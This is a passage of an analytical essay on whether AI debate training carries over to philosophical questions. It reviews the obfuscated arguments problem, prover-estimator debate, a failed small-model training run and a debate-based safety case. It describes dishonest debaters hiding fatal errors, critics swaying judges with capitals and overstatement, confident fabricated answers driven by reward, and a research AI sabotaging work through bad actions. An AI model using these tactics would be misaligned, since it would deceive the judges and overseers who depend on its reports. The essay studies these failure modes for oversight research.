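4. So debate training on questions with known answers should also improve a model's arguments on questions without them.

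The evidence for premise 1 is mixed. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters learned to quote more but not to rebut usefully. A critic that Kenton and colleagues trained with the answer key was slow to learn to lead a judge to the right verdict.

Premise 2 is less obvious than it looks, because supporting a claim takes different skills for different questions. A QuALITY debater learns to quote a revealing sentence from a story. In a dispute about whether it is wrong to break a promise to someone who has died, there is no story to quote, so a debater has to find a good comparison or draw a distinction. A model earns the same reward in training whether it has learned the general habit of supporting claims or only the narrow habit of quoting.

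In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith suggests that much of philosophy is ordinary clear reasoning, logic, and rules of thumb that have worked in fields with clearer answers, such as preferring simpler theories. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, also mentions the analytic reasoning that lawyers use and the calibration of good forecasters. If he is right, a model can get better at philosophy by improving these skills, whether or not it does so through debate.

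The best support for premise 3 comes from human evolution. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog points out that evolution never selected people for solving Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when someone has already predicted your choice. It selected for a general ability to reason, which people then used to work out some philosophy. This makes it plausible that some kinds of practice on other problems carry over to philosophy. But our ancestors faced far more varied problems than those in a collection of competition mathematics, and philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem.

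### Shulman's plan

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, told 80,000 Hours that he expects AI advice to reach fields that people now treat as matters of subjective judgement, philosophy among them. Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan of Shulman's for getting there:

1. Train several superintelligent AIs, each with its own "epistemic constitution", which is a set of rules for forming beliefs. One might trust intuitions about particular cases more than general principles, while another might put simplicity ahead of a close fit to the data.
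2. Test them all on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting.
3. Put philosophical questions to the ones with the best record and trust their answers, perhaps combining the views of several.

Researchers could easily adapt the plan to debate, which it doesn't mention. They could train debaters under several sets of rules, keep the rules that most often led to correct answers, and use those rules on conceptual questions.

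The main objection, which Bentham's Bulldog raises himself, is that a method could have an excellent record in science and still go wrong in ethics. Good reasoning in science may consist largely of finding simple theories that fit the data, while good reasoning in ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions. He replies that the plan seems to get about as close to the right answers as we can get, and that a superintelligence might start with better intuitions than ours because it wouldn't share common human biases, such as neglecting the scale of a problem.

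The first part of this reply is weak, because the best available method can still be a bad one. The plan also provides no way to choose between constitutions that perform the same on its tests. Suppose two of them agree about everything in physics and forecasting, but one gives great weight to the intuition that we owe something to people who don't exist yet and the other gives it none. Their test records will be identical, so the plan leaves the choice between them to chance, although that choice could decide a large part of ethics.

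A better reply is to add philosophical questions to the test where experts do agree, such as whether a given critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument works. That would catch some bad constitutions. It would also mean relying less on transfer, because the test would now include some of the target subject. (Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions at perhaps 60 percent. That is a guess about whether it is possible at all, not about whether this plan would work.)

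### Philosophy as extending concepts to new cases

Carlsmith's own account of philosophy strengthens the objection. He thinks one of philosophers' main tasks is to work out how our concepts apply to unfamiliar cases. For example, someone might define knowledge as justified true belief, then consider a person who reads the right time off a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and justified, but most people wouldn't say she knows the time, so we have to give up either the definition or the intuition.

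He compares this to a model facing questions unlike its training data. On this view, a hard conceptual question is itself an out-of-distribution test, even for a debater trained only on philosophy.

Carlsmith also thinks that some of these extensions may have no objectively correct answer, especially in ethics. Our existing moral practices may not settle whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, but we may still care a great deal about how an AI extends those practices. If so, success in mathematics can't show that a model will extend our concepts in ways we would endorse. Teaching it to do this would be more like raising someone in a culture than teaching them algebra.

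He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be capable of this kind of philosophy by default, and worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it. Debate rewards whichever extension persuades the judge, so it would help with that problem only to the extent that the judge's verdicts match what people would endorse after reflection. Philosophy also lacks the feedback that forecasters can get by practising on questions that resolve soon.

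### Disputes that never reach a checkable step

A philosophical dispute may have nothing like the quotation that settles a hidden-text debate. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether curing a million mild headaches matters more than saving one person from torture. One shows that her opponent's principle forbids some trade-offs that everybody makes, and the opponent shows that her principle would permit torture for trivial benefits. Both points may be correct, but the judge still has to decide which consequence is worse, and that is more or less the original question.

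The best reply is that debate can settle many smaller points, such as whether a principle has the consequence that someone attributes to it. Removing bad arguments is useful even when the final question stays open. Nobody appears to have counted how often philosophical debates get stuck like this, so any estimate is a guess.

A debate can also fail to find the flawed step in an argument even when each step is easy to check. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates, many about physics problems, with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem.

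Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. A quick test proves that the number has factors without finding them, and the honest debater presents that proof. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without factoring the number, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool anyone in practice, but they believe they could build less obvious ones for every physics question they studied.

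In their recipe, a debater picks a plausible subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if it is wrong, argues that the subclaim supports the answer, and repeats. If the subclaims are independent, a debater defending a wrong answer has only about a one in a thousand chance of making ten without a false one. Almost any conclusion is easy to defend with several false claims to build on.

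Now consider what the judge sees. Suppose an argument has 200 steps, and the judge thinks it equally likely that all of them are sound or that exactly one is flawed. The judge checks 20 at random and finds nothing wrong. The probability of a flaw is now

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5} \approx 0.47$$

so all that checking has hardly changed anything.

Barnes and Christiano also point out that experts can often be 90 percent sure of something without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Their confidence may rest on long experience. The problem might be even worse in philosophy, because it has no equivalent of the quick test that shows an error must exist somewhere, but this is conjecture. The debates with people show that the problem can arise, but they don't show how often trained models would cause it.

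### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a different game, in which nobody has to find the hidden error:

1. A prover answers a question, and an estimator gives its own probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover breaks the claim into subclaims. The estimator gives probabilities for them, including how likely they are to be true together.
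3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and the process repeats. The prover gains when the estimator's probabilities in one round contradict those in the round before, in the direction that the prover predicted. The estimator loses the same amount.
5. In the last round, human judgement settles the remaining claim directly.

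Suppose a dishonest prover offers 20 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can reject the conclusion without locating the error by reporting that exactly one subclaim is false and giving each a 95 percent chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true subclaim, where the estimator is off by only five points, so the prover gains very little.

The price is that some good arguments fail too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require arguments to be "stable". If each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most $\varepsilon$, then

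$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

where a smaller $\rho$ means a more stable argument. In their example, two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is what the majority of studies show. Overturning it means flipping a quarter of the favourable studies, so $\rho$ is 4. An argument with twelve premises that all have to be true is much more fragile. If each premise has a 1 percent chance of being false, the conclusion can have up to a 12 percent chance of failing, so $\rho$ is 12.

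The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as $\rho^d$, where $d$ is the number of levels. With three levels of twelve subclaims, $\rho^d$ is 64 for arguments like the drug example and 1,728 for arguments in which every premise is necessary. Since 1,728 is also the total number of final steps, the method saves nothing when every premise is necessary.

Philosophers use both kinds of argument. A deductive proof that free will is impossible may fail if one premise fails. The back-and-forth between intuitions and principles that Carlsmith describes gives each intuition only limited weight, so it may be much more stable. Nobody has measured the stability of either. A prover with an unstable argument tends to lose even when the conclusion is true, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the safe way to fail.

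Their guarantee also has limits that matter for conceptual questions. It assumes that human judgement on the final steps is correct, so it offers no protection if people are systematically wrong about them. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its procedure for constructing one requires the true answers, so it can't be run in practice. The bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims per level, which is 512 for three subclaims and about 69 billion for twelve. A real model may need far less than this bound, but large savings require many subclaims per level, where the guarantee is weakest. A July 2026 revision also corrects an error in the main theorem, which had defined stability in terms of the wrong probabilities.

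### A failed attempt to train it

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to play this game on QuALITY questions. They replaced the human judge with a stronger model. They trained the estimator to match that model's verdicts on subclaims and rewarded the prover for exposing the estimator's mistakes and reaching correct answers.

The models learned very little. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and the prover barely changed. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims drifted away from the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator kept giving probabilities near 50 percent even though it could read the passage.

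Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory don't automatically become something a model can learn, and say the failure isn't merely a matter of scale. Their evidence for this is thin. The smallest model trained for at most 100 rounds, and its prover was updated only every fifth round, or about 20 times. The 8-billion-parameter model took four days to complete 120 rounds. A prover that hardly changes after so few updates may simply need more training.

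They say the results don't refute prover-estimator debate. They also didn't measure obfuscation, and shallow debates about stories leave little room for it. But the experiment shows that small models may be unable to break a claim into sensible parts, an ability the theory assumes. That would also be a problem on philosophical questions, where breaking up the question is often the hardest part.

### Whether training on answer keys narrows a model

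Training on questions with known answers could instead make a model worse at open ones. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* suggests that such training (RLVR) may narrow the range of a model's ideas and discourage it from admitting uncertainty. If so, a version saved before most of this training might be better at philosophy.

An invented example shows how a model can improve and narrow at once. Before training, it solves each of two problems 10 percent of the time. Afterwards it solves one of them 90 percent of the time and the other never. With one attempt per problem, its average score rises from 10 to 45 percent. With $k$ attempts, the chance of solving a problem at least once is

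$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

where $p$ is the chance on each attempt. With 50 attempts, the old model almost always solves both problems and the new one solves only the first. On a philosophical question, the lost solution might be the unusual idea that somebody wanted.

If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, any guess that might be right earns more on average than admitting uncertainty. A guess with a 5 percent chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

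| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| After RLVR, models solve fewer problems given many attempts | Measured on some open models in mathematics and code, but other groups report the opposite with longer, better-controlled training |
| Training makes wording less varied | Measured, but the losses occur at every stage and not only in RLVR |
| RLVR leaves a model with fewer distinct ideas | Conjecture, because the usual measurements compare words |
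| RLVR makes models guess with confidence | OpenAI's o3 gave fabricated answers to 33 percent of factual questions about people, against 16 percent for the earlier o1, but the two differ in more than RLVR |
| RLVR makes models treat open questions as settled | Apparently not measured |

One good reply is that the lost variety may only be less likely to appear, not gone, since asking a model for several candidate answers with probabilities brings some of it back. Another is that some of the missing answers were bad. Research also requires checking steps and holding a long argument together, which this training probably improves. Cooper and colleagues found small differences between models with and without a thinking mode, which give no sign of serious harm, though their study tested how models rate arguments and not how many ideas they produce.

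Debate could make the problem better or worse. In debates on QuALITY, each debater has to defend one of two fixed answers and can never reply that the question is confused. A debater that chooses its own answer could give that reply, and a critic could attack an opponent for claiming too much. This would help only if the judge rewarded honest uncertainty.

### Training on the questions themselves

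Developers could avoid the transfer problem by training debaters from the start on questions without an answer key, since the judge supplies the reward. Kenton and colleagues argue that developers will need this kind of reward anyway, because most tasks are at least partly "fuzzy". For instance, automatic tests can show that a program runs, but not that other programmers will find it easy to maintain. People also can't read millions of tokens of an agent's work quickly enough to grade it, so Kenton and colleagues expect current AI systems to supply much of the reward for training the next ones. People would design the rules of the debate and audit the results.

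This still assumes that the judge tends to favour better answers after hearing a critic, and continues to do so as both debaters learn to influence it. This worked on mathematics, with the help of a limit on the length of critiques. Even with that limit, critics wrote in bold and capitals and announced catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. Kenton and colleagues worry that the limit may also cut out useful criticism. On philosophical questions, researchers would see the critic winning but couldn't easily tell whether it had found real errors or fooled the judge. Nor could they easily tell whether it knew better than the judge, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests it must.

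Bentham's Bulldog proposes getting better judges by having philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whatever their conclusions, then having the best of those AIs grade the next generation, and so on. His main premise is that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. This seems true of many readers of great philosophers. But Claude Opus 4 rated a bad critique highly in the Aunt Dahlia case, which shows how a fluent argument can mislead a capable judge, and each generation could inherit such mistakes. Bentham's Bulldog also admits that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well, in which case better grading would never make them agree. The essay on intermediate checkpoints adds that training against an AI judge of philosophy pulls a model towards what the judge already believes, which would also narrow the model's ideas.

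### Continuing to train after deployment

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, plan to keep debate training going while people use the model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs, written mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, concerns an AI that does research inside an AI company. It works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, perhaps twelve hours, then sends out something like a research paper before the developers reset the datacentre. The argument has four main claims:

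1. Training has made the model good at the debate game.
2. A model that is good at the game gives correct answers most of the time.
3. Its error rate stays low during deployment.
4. The few remaining errors can't add up to a disaster.

The argument for the third claim relies on continued training. Debates evaluate every answer and action during deployment, and the developers regularly retrain the model on the results. If the research moves on to new kinds of question, the training covers them too, so the debater never has to apply its skills to questions very different from those it has trained on.

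For the fourth claim, suppose the model takes $n$ actions between resets, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them are bad, and sabotaging the research would take $Z$ bad actions. The expected number of bad actions, $n\varepsilon$, then has to be well below $Z$. With 2,000 actions and an error rate of 0.1 percent, the expected number is two, which is tolerable if sabotage takes 50. But the error rate has to really be that low, which depends on the judge.

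Buhl and colleagues want the debates to be judged by a model that imitates human judges. The human judges' random mistakes should average out over training, but systematic ones won't. If people consistently prefer a certain kind of bad argument, daily retraining will keep teaching the debater to use it. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing human judges on mathematics, where answers are available, but admit that the results may not carry over to questions whose answers nobody can verify. On those questions, researchers could look for known biases but might miss others. Continued training therefore removes much of the transfer problem for the debater but not for the judge. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

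Another gap matters particularly for conceptual questions. In prover-estimator debate, people judge only the final steps, so a debater could use a word in different senses in different branches of the argument, and each step would look fine by itself. An earlier method would catch this by letting a debater question a saved copy of its opponent about what it meant. Buhl and colleagues hope that someone can combine the two methods.

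They say that current techniques can't yet support a strong version of their argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more broadly, because they tend to justify a system after its developers have built it. Engineers in safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. For debate, that would mean asking before training starts which systematic errors a judge is likely to make and what harm they could do.

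Buhl and colleagues include conceptual questions about AI research in their safety case but exclude questions that involve value judgements, partly because they expect people to be less biased about questions that don't. The safety case therefore wouldn't cover most of ethics, even if every part of it worked.
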